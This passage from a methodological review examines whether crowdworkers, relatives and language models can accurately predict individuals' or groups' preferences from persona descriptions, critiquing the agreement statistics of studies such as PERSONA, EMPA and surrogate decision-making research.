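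The fifth instruction banned ChatGPT and other chatbots and said that workers who used them would be disqualified. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, asking workers directly not to use AI barely reduced its use when nothing practical prevented it. Cheating would be especially damaging here because the study was meant to compare human choices with GPT-4's. If honest workers matched GPT-4 on 65% of questions, and a quarter of the workers instead copied a chatbot that always agreed with it, the majority of three workers would match GPT-4 on 83% of questions instead of 72%. Kappa would rise from about 0.44, a mediocre result, to 0.66, which is in the range the paper reports.

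The researchers reminded workers to answer as they thought the persona would, not according to their own preferences. The instructions present the task as acting but mostly describe it as predicting, so two workers could follow them equally carefully and still do different things.

### Agreement with GPT-4

Castricato and colleagues report that agreement between GPT-4 and the workers, measured by kappa, was mostly 0.6 to 0.8. They conclude that simulated people can be a realistic way to test AI systems without human participants.

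The kappas are imprecise because each persona has only ten questions. With chance agreement of one half, a kappa of 0.6 means eight matches and 0.8 means nine, so the whole range is a difference of one question. The standard error for a single persona is around 0.25, as in the earlier ten-pair example. Taking the majority of three workers also raises agreement. If each worker matched GPT-4 on 75% of questions and made errors independently, the majority would match on 84%, and kappa would rise from 0.50 to 0.69. A typical worker's kappa may therefore be well below 0.6.

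A more serious problem is that GPT-4 had rewritten one answer in each pair to suit the persona. Its instructions were to be subtle and not to mention the persona's attributes. However, in another part of the paper, GPT-4o judged about a third of personalised answers "non-subtle". The workers did not see those answers, but the result suggests that a persona can easily show in the text. A worker who notices that one answer seems written for a gardener can pick it without considering whether the gardener would like it.

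The prompts also called for short answers. One included the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers" for every persona, and the other instructed GPT-4 to use fewer tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, the rewritten answer was always the shorter one, and a worker could have ignored the persona and picked the shorter answer every time. If GPT-4 chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time, as it did in the larger dataset, this worker would have agreed with it on 96% of questions, for a kappa of 0.92, which is higher than the kappa for the workers who presumably read the description.

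The 96% figure also helps explain what the reported kappa measures. At that rate, GPT-4 would have picked the rewritten answer on all ten questions for about two-thirds of the personas. If the researchers had coded choices as "rewritten" or "original", kappa for those personas would have been zero or impossible to calculate. The reported values make more sense if the researchers coded choices by position, as "first" or "second". In that case, a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 mostly means the workers, like GPT-4, usually chose the rewritten answer.

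The paper is also inconsistent about which AI model agreed best with people. It tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mistral Large. The main text first highlights GPT-4's high agreement, then ranks Llama 3 and Mistral Large above GPT-4 and Qwen 2. A figure caption also lists Llama 3 and Mistral Large among the models with the highest agreement, but then lists both Llama 3 and GPT-4 as having "relatively low accuracy". The study is therefore weak evidence for any ranking of the models, including the claim that GPT-4 is especially good at playing people.

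The evidence shows only that GPT-4 and groups of workers often make the same choice when they see the same description and the same two answers. This agreement could come from shared understanding, a shared stereotype, or both responding to which answer is shorter or tailored. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match real preferences and that invented personas can perpetuate stereotypes. They could have separated some of the explanations for the agreement by showing workers answers rewritten for a different persona. If workers still preferred the rewritten answer, the fit between answer and described persona could not be the reason.

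### Short sentences and prose profiles

PersonaChat, a dialogue dataset from 2018, presented personas as short first-person sentences about things like hobbies, pets and family, rather than as lists of attributes. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the personas, each about five sentences long. Other workers then took on one persona each and chatted in pairs, trying to get to know each other. The researchers also had workers reword the personas, because people chatting in character tended to repeat the sentences they had received.

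A five-fact persona suits conversation because the facts are easy to remember and the worker can invent the rest. In a preference task, however, the facts may be irrelevant to the question.

PersonaChat nevertheless became a standard source of personas. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 studies published between January 2023 and April 2025 that used personas with language models. A third of the studies used an existing dataset such as PersonaChat unchanged, and another 16% made only minor changes. One group of studies drew personas from "real conversations", but most of these used modified versions of PersonaChat, in which the speakers were paid workers playing invented characters.

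*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies "vibe-testing", the habit of judging AI models by trying them on one's own tasks. It describes personas in short prose profiles. One is a student who uses Python for statistics courses and needs code that is "very clear and well-explained". Another is an advanced developer who wants efficient solutions with little guidance. Six graduate students compared AI answers to coding questions for a beginner and an advanced developer, with 12 comparisons each. The researchers asked which answer served the persona better. The persona might not choose that answer, since a beginner might pick one that is bad for them.

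Pairs of annotators agreed on the better answer to ordinary coding questions 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote some questions to include the persona's own background and requests. Agreement on these fell to 40% and kappa to −0.17, slightly worse than chance. They call this result inconclusive because only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten questions. The 94% figure should also be treated with caution, because they had removed very long answers and pairs on which AI judges disagreed too much, which left the annotators with mostly easy cases.

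In interviews afterwards, annotators said the task was difficult. Some had skimmed the longest answers and relied on rules of thumb. They also struggled to tell whether an answer met technical requests they didn't fully understand, such as a particular analysis of the code's efficiency. These annotators were graduate students, and the task required them to understand code. Ordinary crowdworkers would have similar trouble if the retired nurse asked about drug interactions, because they couldn't tell which answer a nurse would find competent.

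The annotators also judged seven separate qualities. On ordinary questions, they agreed about which answer had the more suitable tone 98% of the time, but about which was clearer only 49% of the time. Many of the disagreements about clarity involved someone choosing a tie, and agreement was 75% when ties were excluded. When Itzhak and colleagues had AI models judge the same kind of comparison, they gave clarity the highest weight for the beginner and tone the lowest. The human annotators therefore agreed most about the quality that was supposed to matter least to the persona. Their agreement on the overall winner doesn't show that they had the same idea of what a beginner needs.

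### A long card and first-person questions

More detailed persona descriptions can leave less to the imagination. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, tried them for a benchmark of how well chatbots support people in distress. Their example persona card is well over a thousand words long. It describes Lin Xiaoyue, who is 23 and has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam. She works from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. and hopes to become an investigative journalist. The card also covers her childhood, her fear of failure, an evening when she watched a professor tending a dying gardenia, and an argument with her parents.

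It also lists what she wants from a conversation. Her top priority is for someone to recognise her determination, and advice on how to study matters much less to her. Slogans about hard work irritate her. An annotator who remembers these details can often work out which reply she would prefer without needing to imagine being her.

In a small pilot study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators studied a persona card until they could answer consistently in character. They then read a conversation and rated each of the chatbot's turns on whether it picked up what the persona left unspoken, felt accepting and offered concrete help. The question was "Would I, as this persona, feel understood and supported?" The researchers chose this wording because they thought that judging replies as an outsider misses the point of empathy. Unlike PERSONA's instructions, theirs consistently asked annotators to answer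 as the persona.

It didn't work well enough. The annotators disagreed substantially, and Zhang and colleagues decided not to treat the ratings as ground truth for testing small changes in their automated scores. They give several reasons:

- Annotators couldn't reliably become people whose lives were unfamiliar, such as elite climbers or patients with rare diseases. They had similar trouble with extreme personalities, such as someone with profound self-loathing. The ratings turned into what the paper calls "stereotype-driven role-play".
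- The same reply can comfort one person and sound patronising to another. To find the right rating for a persona, researchers would need people who actually match it, and they can rarely recruit enough of them.
- Annotators' own values, taste in language and mood affected their ratings. The same person's standards also drifted over time.

These are unusually frank reasons for not relying on one's own data, but they are observations from a pilot, not measured results. The paper gives no sample size or agreement statistic and doesn't compare the annotators with real climbers or patients. The claim about stereotypes is also hard to reconcile with the annotators' disagreement, because people who share a stereotype should agree. The annotators may have had different stereotypes or filled the gaps with their own tastes.

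The pilot also doesn't directly contradict PERSONA, because rating how supported someone feels leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between two answers, especially when one is shorter and tailored to the persona.

| Study | Who took part | Persona | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, 2018 | Mechanical Turk workers | About five short sentences | Chat in character | Not a judgement task |
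| Castricato and colleagues | 80 Prolific participants | List of attributes | Choose what the persona would prefer | Kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 with GPT-4 |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Six graduate students | Short prose profile | Choose what serves the persona better | Kappa of 0.80 between people, or −0.17 on personalised questions |
| *EMPA* | Annotators in a small pilot | Card of over 1,000 words | Rate each reply as the persona | Substantial disagreement, no figure |

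The table can't show which format is best, since the studies also differed in their participants, questions and answers. For a fair comparison, researchers would describe the same person in several formats and randomly assign workers to them.

Zhang and colleagues relied on a test they call Persona Flip instead of human ratings. They kept a conversation and the chatbot's reply the same but reversed some of the priorities on the persona card, so that a persona who had wanted analysis, for example, now disliked it. The reply had suited the original persona, so its score should have fallen. The automated score fell in 72.5% of the 251 pairs. The average fall was 1.22 points but the median change was 0.17, so many of the falls were tiny and a smaller number were large.

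The test shows that the automated score depends on the persona, but not that a real person with those priorities would agree with the score. A similar test would work well with human workers. Researchers could show the same two answers to workers playing people with opposite priorities. If the choices stayed the same, the workers would be ignoring the persona. In the PERSONA study, this would have separated workers who used the persona description from those who just chose the shorter answer.

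### Choosing the attributes

Researchers also have to decide which facts about a person to include. Gender was the most common demographic attribute in the 63 studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 25. Age appeared in 19, race or ethnicity in 17, political views in 16, education in 14 and religion in 12. Disability appeared in only five and sexual orientation in three. About half of the papers mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text. In 43% of the studies, the target was an undefined general population, and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

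Popular attributes may not be useful. Castricato and colleagues had AI models pick out the parts of a persona that were relevant to a question, and the models left out age and lifestyle most often. In another test, the researchers added a fourth attribute to personas that had three and measured how much the choices changed, and no single attribute had a dominant effect. Both tests relied on AI models, so they don't show what matters to real people, but they suggest that a persona's age often has little bearing on a typical question. A worker who sees "73" at the top of a list may still assume that the age was included for a reason.

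PERSONA used census data to create personas that closely matched the American population on characteristics such as age and income. That match doesn't solve the problem, because a sample can include the right number of 73-year-olds even if the preferences attributed to them are all wrong.

Researchers could instead state the preferences directly, as the coding profiles and Lin Xiaoyue's card do. This makes the task easier but changes what it measures. A worker who picks the short answer after reading "she prefers short answers" has shown only that they read the description, whereas a worker told only "she is seventy" has to rely on beliefs about seventy-year-olds.

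The most informative details are probably facts about a person's experience that bear on the question without giving away the answer. For the retired nurse, these might include which medicines she takes, what she already knows about them, and what happened the last time she followed a chatbot's advice. Workers would still have to infer her answer, but from better evidence than her age.

Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, worked backwards from pairs of answers that people had already judged. They asked AI models to describe someone who might prefer each answer. In one pair, about taking brownies to a cake sale, most people preferred a simple answer, but a practical person might prefer the rejected one because it explained how to package the brownies.

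Each description was a single sentence with a trait and a preference. One reads, "The user is direct and to-the-point, preferring concise and specific information sources." To reduce stereotyping, the researchers told the models to use broad traits, interests and needs instead of protected attributes such as race. They then gave each description to GPT-4o and asked which answer that person would prefer. For descriptions by the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time.

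A model saw both answers, wrote a description to explain a preference for one of them, and often stated that preference in the description. GPT-4o then had to identify the preferred answer from that description. A human worker could probably do this too, but success would be evidence that the description was clear, so this figure doesn't measure how well the models, or a worker, would understand a real person.

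Three PhD students rated 80 of the descriptions and found the people who might prefer rejected answers about as plausible as those who might prefer chosen ones, though the students expected the first group to be somewhat less common. On one dataset, descriptions for chosen answers often used words like "meticulous", while those for rejected answers used words like "concise". If the finding about plausibility holds more widely, a worker who goes against the majority when playing a retired nurse, for example, may have pictured a less common but possible version of that person rather than made a mistake.

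Balepur and colleagues also point out that one choice can have several explanations. When comparing answers to a question about what to eat tonight, someone might prefer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" because they want a vegetarian option, like the enthusiasm or prefer a shorter answer. A persona built from a single choice may therefore capture the wrong reason and predict the next choice badly.

Real people can also combine traits that an invented persona would not. Itzhak and colleagues built one profile from the videos of *Fireship*, a YouTube channel about advanced coding, and compared it with their invented advanced developer. AI judges acting for the invented developer preferred GPT-5.1's answers to those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 91% of ordinary coding questions, compared with 28% for the *Fireship* profile. The researchers attribute the gap to the *Fireship* profile's preference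 for simple, tutorial-style explanations, which they hadn't given to their invented expert. The comparison used only 25 questions, and a profile based on videos made for an audience may not match what their creator wants from a chatbot.

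## Tests against one real person's answers

If a persona describes a real person who has already answered the question, a researcher can compare that answer with the worker's guess. Few studies have done this with online workers, so some of the best evidence comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers have long asked people to predict a partner's or patient's answers.

### Predicting survey answers from a profile

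Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran the most direct test with crowdworkers in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They used OpinionQA, which contains questions from a Pew Research Center survey panel along with the participants' answers and demographic details. They chose one two-option question from each of 15 topics. The profiles covered ten facts: age, sex, country of residence, education, citizenship, marital status, religion, party, ideology and income.

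The human part of the study used 300 cases, each pairing one real person's profile with one question. Thirty Americans on Prolific handled 30 cases each, so three workers judged every case. They inferred how the person would respond and rated their certainty from 1 to 100. The instructions did not tell them to pretend to be the person, and GPT-4 received the same instructions. Ratings above 80 counted as high certainty.

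| Share of correct answers | All cases | High certainty | Lower certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 190 of 300 (63.3%) | 30 of 42 (71.4%) | 160 of 258 (62.0%) |
| Individual workers | 536 of 899 (59.6%) | 94 of 146 (64.4%) | 442 of 753 (58.7%) |
| GPT-4 | 187 of 300 (62.3%) | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 149 of 252 (59.1%) |

The 95% interval around the workers' 63.3% runs from about 58% to 69%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the cases came from a small set of questions and only 30 workers. The difference of three cases between the workers and GPT-4 is far too small to show that either did better.

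Dong and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that GPT-4 beat humans on high-certainty cases. The intervals for accuracy overlap (about 56% to 83% for the workers and 66% to 88% for GPT-4), and each was scored on the cases it rated as high-certainty, which may have differed. The figures do support the claim that GPT-4's certainty was informative. It was right much more often when it was certain, and the same gap appeared in a larger test with about 3,000 cases (80% against 60%). The workers' gap in accuracy between high and lower certainty could easily be due to chance.

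An accuracy of 63% is clearly better than a coin toss, but always guessing the most common answer could do as well without using the profile. If 65% of Americans choose the same option, that guess will be right 65% of the time. The paper doesn't give this baseline for the 300 cases. Its closest comparison is a test in which a model answered OpinionQA questions without a profile, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.5%. The paper attributes these figures to Command R+, but the scores with a profile are identical to GPT-4's elsewhere in the paper.

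### Whether the workers agreed

Two workers gave the same answer 59.7% of the time, which Dong and colleagues call "a reasonably high level of internal consistency". That description is generous, because the agreement is only 0.19 after correcting for chance, and Anthropic called 63% agreement poor.

The figure is more interesting when compared with the workers' accuracy. If each worker is right 59.6% of the time and their errors are independent, two workers will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

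$$0.596^2 + 0.404^2 \approx 0.52$$

The workers agreed about eight percentage points more often than that, so something besides independent hits on the right answer was linking their choices.

The published totals also allow an estimate of how often the workers were wrong together. Since a two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement, an agreement figure of 0.597 means they were unanimous on about 118 of the 300 cases. The first column below is calculated from that count, the 190 correct majorities and the 536 correct individual answers. The second column assumes independent errors. The third assumes that the workers all knew the answer in 19% of cases and guessed in the rest, which would also produce an individual accuracy of 59.6%.

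| Workers who were right | Estimate from the published totals | Independent errors | Known in 19% of cases, guessed in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 82 | 64 | 88 |
| Two | 108 | 129 | 91 |
| One | 74 | 87 | 91 |
| None | 36 | 20 | 30 |

When all three workers agreed, their verdict matched the real person's answer about 69% of the time, compared with about 59% for the majority verdict when they split. Unanimity was therefore only a modest sign of accuracy.

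The 36 unanimous errors may reflect a shared stereotype or wrong guesses that happened to match. Independent errors would have produced only 20, but the third column has 30 unanimous errors without any stereotype, because three people who guess will sometimes make the same wrong guess. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check in the individual cases whether the shared errors all went in the direction that the person's party or age would suggest.

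### When the profile lacks the relevant facts

Dong and colleagues blame much of the inaccuracy on "persona sparsity", their term for the problem that a profile may not contain the facts needed to answer the question. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting what they like to drink. Without the relevant facts, even a careful worker with no stereotypes would have to guess.

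One test removed facts from the profiles that GPT-4 saw. With all ten facts, GPT-4 was highly certain in 480 of about 3,000 OpinionQA cases. With only education, location and ethnicity, the number fell to 239, and with only religion it fell to ten. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 63% to 61% and then 59%.

These were survey questions, so the results don't show how well the workers would predict someone's choice between two AI answers. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on such choices using PRISM, a dataset in which real people scored answers from several chatbots. GPT-4 predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time with a profile and 68.5% without one. A profile containing only the person's religion gave the same accuracy, about 72.7%, as the full PRISM profile of nine facts.

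The researchers' explanation is that one of the two PRISM answers was often so much better that the person's identity hardly mattered. They had also removed near-ties and refusals, which made the remaining choices easier. A worker could therefore score well on a test like this by picking the better answer and ignoring the profile.

GPT-4 did best, at 94.6%, on a dataset of Reddit posts in which one of two replies openly matched the profile. If the profile says someone enjoys the outdoors, for example, it is easy to choose "I love hiking" over a reply about watching films indoors. Dong and colleagues argue that this is closer to following instructions than to understanding a person. The same objection applies to PERSONA, where GPT-4 had rewritten one of the answers to suit the persona.

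### What newer models can predict

GPT-4, which scored 62.3%, was released before most of today's models. Newer models are far more capable in general, but they still have trouble predicting individual people, probably because greater ability doesn't make up for facts missing from a profile.

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, on another set of Pew questions. The models received eight of a person's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic facts. Adding the facts barely improved predictions of that person's other answers. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's previous answers predicted their responses better than demographics did. These findings may not apply to estimates for whole groups, because errors about individuals can cancel out.

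When the person is real, a profile detailed enough to help a worker may also identify its subject. In the same Pew sample, four demographic facts were enough to single out 0.1% of respondents, eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%.

Predictions of people's judgements of AI output show similar limits. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models matched about half of individual evaluators' judgements, close to the score for always giving each evaluator's most common label. The consensus of three human raters matched 77% to 80%, but this figure is inflated because the evaluator was one of the three, so the consensus was correct whenever at least one of the others agreed with them.

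*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four AI judges could tell which parts of a personalised research tool's output its real users had disliked. The judges saw the same material as the users, plus six worked examples. Each disliked output came with two that the user had liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did better, but only on strong preferences. All these tasks differ from Dong and colleagues' task, so the scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's.

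Some new studies still use outsiders to represent real users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), Prolific workers judged what real ChatGPT-style conversations revealed about the users. Agreement among the workers was low (kappa = 0.31). They were often unsure about traits that an AI model had inferred, most commonly because the model had overgeneralised. For instance, it had concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. The original users, who could have confirmed or corrected these inferences, took no part.

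### Reading someone's own words

A person's own writing should reveal more about them than a list of demographic facts. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much readers could learn from it. The researchers recruited 123 social media users through CloudResearch's Connect and collected 729 of their posts. The users labelled each of their own posts with the emotions it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral".

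Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, while the other three differed from the author on at least two of these. The researchers compared each trio's majority verdict with the author's labels. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the trio's verdict includes most of the author's emotions and few others.

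| | Similar readers | Dissimilar readers | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 across emotions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Median F1 for a post | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Median kappa across emotions | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The median of zero means that for at least half of the posts, the dissimilar readers' majority verdict contained none of the author's emotions. The large gap between similar and dissimilar readers on this measure may partly reflect how majority voting works with so many options. If three readers each choose a different emotion, none gets a majority. When Li and colleagues scored readers individually, similar readers averaged 0.30 and dissimilar readers 0.28, a small but statistically significant difference.

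Narrowing the choice to seven broad categories raised the scores to 0.47 and 0.45, so confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explained only some of the errors. The AI models, from 2023 and 2024, did better than both groups of people. Telling them the author's age, gender and race hardly changed their scores.

Readers identified an author's feelings well when the post contained a word or phrase like "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the feeling depended on context they didn't have. One author introduced a pet dove named Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, although the text gave only the dove's name and species.

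The post authors' labels weren't perfect either. Two of the researchers looked for labels that the post could not reasonably justify, and the team flagged 9.2% as spurious. They kept these in the analysis because nobody else can check what an author felt. An author may have clicked carelessly or had a feeling that the words didn't show, so no predictor can be expected to match someone's answers every time.

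Finding readers of the same age, gender and race took considerable effort and brought only a small improvement, so demographic matching can't be assumed to solve the problem. Matching on relevant experience might help more, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. For a question about prescriptions, another retired nurse may be a better stand-in for the nurse than someone who shares only her age and race.

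### Imagining another person's view

Instructions like "put yourself in her shoes" are based on the idea that imagining someone's perspective helps people understand it. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) first asked 336 Mechanical Turk workers whether this would improve accuracy in various tests, and 68% expected it to. They then ran 25 experiments and found no reliable improvement.

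In the first 15 experiments, participants tried to judge strangers' emotions from photographs, tell real smiles from fake ones or detect lies. In the next nine, most participants predicted how a partner or a stranger they had just met would rate activities, films, jokes, art or opinions. In each experiment, one group was told to imagine being the other person. The control group also made predictions, but was given no special instructions or was told it could use any strategy.

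Across all 25 experiments, imagining the other person's perspective slightly reduced accuracy, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.32). If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen participant from the imagining group would be more accurate than one from the control group about 44% of the time. The result depended partly on how the researchers measured accuracy. In the nine experiments with partners and new acquaintances, imagining the other person's perspective made people's errors significantly larger but didn't change the number of exact answers.

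Two of the experiments told one group of participants to imagine how they would react if they were their partner, and another to concentrate on what their partner thought or had done in the past. Neither instruction was reliably better. In a persona task, whether workers are told to "choose as her" or "predict what she would choose" may therefore matter less than the information they receive, although the experiments involved couples, not written personas.

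A crowdworker's position is closer to that of a stranger. In one experiment, strangers had a short conversation and then predicted each other's agreement with 21 statements on a seven-point scale. Random choices would get three exactly right on average. The control group got 3.4 and the imagining group 3.8, yet they thought they had got eight or nine.

The lack of improvement across many tests doesn't prove that imagining never helps. It might remind people of something they know but would otherwise overlook. A worker who hasn't thought about the nurse at all may also benefit from being told to do so, whereas the control participants in these experiments already knew they were predicting another person's answers.

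### Why asking works better

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted the other's views on 20 statements. First, some wrote for five minutes about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking for the partner's opinions on all or half of the statements.

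| Preparation | Exact answers out of 20 | Correlation with partner's answers | Answers they thought were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, people predict answers better after hearing them. Imagining did not improve accuracy because it gave participants no new information, only a different way of thinking about the same memories and assumptions. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, since they were similarly confident whether they had asked or imagined.

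Discussing half the statements improved participants' predictions only for that half. The statements came from a questionnaire designed to have unrelated items, so knowing someone's opinion about policing was little help in predicting whether they liked foreign travel. Wang and colleagues' Pew questions were all about economic inequality, which may be why earlier answers were more useful there. A retired nurse's views on pension policy would probably not help a worker predict whether she wants a detailed answer about her prescriptions, but her reaction to a similar answer might.

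### Projecting one's own view

People who don't know what someone else thinks often assume that person agrees with them. Psychologists call this projection. A worker who likes short answers might choose the short one for the nurse and sincerely believe they based the choice on her profile.

Eyal and colleagues measured projection by comparing participants' predictions with their own opinions. In one experiment with couples, the correlation was 0.57 in the control group and 0.37 among those told to imagine being their partner. The instruction reduced projection, but accuracy stayed about the same, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46 between predictions and the partner's real answers. Across the nine comparisons in which people predicted preferences or opinions, the reduction in projection was not statistically significant.

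Projection is reasonable when two people are alike, because one person's opinion is then good evidence about the other's. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had projected their own views completely. In their own experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as they did. These participants projected much more but were not significantly less accurate.

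Projection works better when people's views vary less. If a group splits 70 to 30 between two answers, a random member who predicts another's answer by giving their own will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the group splits 90 to 10, they will be right 82% of the time. Always choosing the more popular answer would be right 70% and 90% of the time, but a worker has to know which answer that is. If retired nurses mostly agree on a question, they may therefore predict another retired nurse's answer fairly well by giving their own, without trying to imagine her.

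By the same calculation, the individual workers in the study by Dong and colleagues could have reached 59.6% just by giving their own opinions, if Americans split about 72 to 28 on the questions. The paper doesn't report the workers' own opinions, so we can't tell how many of the correct answers came from the profiles and how many from projection.

If workers all project their own preferences onto the persona, they will agree with each other about as often as they do when choosing for themselves, but they may agree more often if they share a stereotype. Comparing the same workers' roleplayed and first-person choices could therefore help to distinguish projection from stereotyping, although useful facts in the profile might also increase agreement.

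Relying less on stereotypes can also lower accuracy when the stereotypes are partly true. Eyal and colleagues point to evidence that beliefs about age groups are often fairly accurate. A worker who assumes that a seventy-year-old nurse differs from a twenty-year-old student may be right on average, but can't tell from that assumption which seventy-year-olds are exceptions.

### Relatives who predict patients' choices

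When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative to decide as the patient would have, a task similar to persona roleplay. This standard is known as substituted judgement. Researchers test relatives' accuracy by asking patients what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and asking the relatives to predict their answers.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 systematic review of 16 studies in which relatives or other representatives predicted patients' answers about treatment. Across 2,595 patient-representative pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no clear difference.

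The 68% is only slightly above the 63% that Prolific workers achieved with a short profile. However, the two tests used different questions, and the share of people who gave the most common answer also differed, so the small gap doesn't show that relatives know little more than strangers.

Shalowitz and colleagues used surveys of Americans to devise a simple rule for predicting patients' choices. It assumes that everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody wants it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time without using any information about the individual patient. The relatives, who had often known the patient for years, were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were easier than the average in the review, and the researchers had to interpret some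 vague descriptions of a patient's chances.

Some of the medical evidence is more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median accuracy of 71% across studies, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study in that review, earlier discussion was associated with better predictions, and in another, relatives did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. By contrast, *I Wish I Knew* concludes from earlier research that planning and discussion don't easily improve accuracy. The experiment with couples suggests that the results may be mixed because a general conversation doesn't always cover the particular decision that the relative later has to predict.

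*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which relatives were more accurate when researchers told them to use substituted judgement. Without that instruction, some may have chosen what they thought was best for the patient. A clear question can prevent that misunderstanding, but it may not stop people from projecting their own preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

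High accuracy can also hide a failure to predict unusual preferences. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients and their representatives about treatment for a stroke. For the choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the representatives were right 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18. Nearly all the patients wanted the drug, and nearly all the representatives predicted that they would. Five patients refused it, and only one of their representatives predicted this.

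## Tests against the views of real groups

A researcher can ask workers how retired nurses in general would choose, instead of asking them to predict one retired nurse's choice. This should be easier, because workers don't need to know how one nurse differs from the rest. Researchers can check the answers by asking real members of the group the same question. The main tests so far used offensive comments instead of chatbot answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tasks.

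### Guessing what another party finds offensive

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents on Mechanical Turk to judge 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Each worker said how offensive they found a comment and how offensive the other two groups would find it. For example, Republicans predicted that Independents would find it offensive to say that Trump and everyone else associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison, but the Independents didn't.

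About 20 workers judged each comment, and each worker earned $0.10 per comment, or $3 for a batch of 30. The researchers expected a batch to take 15 minutes, but the median was 23, which works out to about $7.80 an hour. In the pilot study, 66% of the 117 workers were Democrats, 23% were Republicans and 11% were Independents. Twenty workers from that pool would have included only about two Independents, so the researchers reserved at least six places per comment for each group and gave the other two to whoever came first.

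They took the majority verdict within each group and used Cohen's kappa to compare predictions with the predicted group's own verdicts. The table covers the 1,110 comments on general politics, and its last column shows how closely the two groups' own opinions matched.

| Who predicted | Whose reaction | Prediction and real verdict | The two groups' own opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
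| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and the group that others understood least. A simpler explanation may be that Republicans' opinions were furthest from everyone else's. As the last column shows, Republicans would still have come last if all the workers had just repeated their own opinions. Compared with that benchmark, Republicans gained 0.04 when predicting Democrats, the largest gain in the table, and lost 0.02 when predicting Independents.

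Each group's predictions matched the other group's views only slightly better than its own opinions did, with a gain in kappa of at most 0.04. With 1,110 comments and chance agreement of about one half, a kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so even the largest gain could be due to chance. Workers may have projected their own views, or they may have tried to adjust for the other group and been wrong about as often as they were right.

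### Predictors who agree with each other

Democrats and Independents agreed fairly well on what Republicans would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.49. This was higher than the agreement between their own opinions (0.43) and either group's accuracy about Republicans (0.37 and 0.35). Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a team of Democratic and Independent moderators would look consistent when judging on behalf of Republicans but still often be wrong. This could happen if both groups used the same rule of thumb, such as assuming that Republicans take offence at any criticism of Trump.

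The pattern was more extreme for 600 comments that mentioned abortion. Republicans and Independents agreed on what Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57, but their predictions matched the Democrats' own judgements no better than chance (kappas of −0.05 and 0.00).

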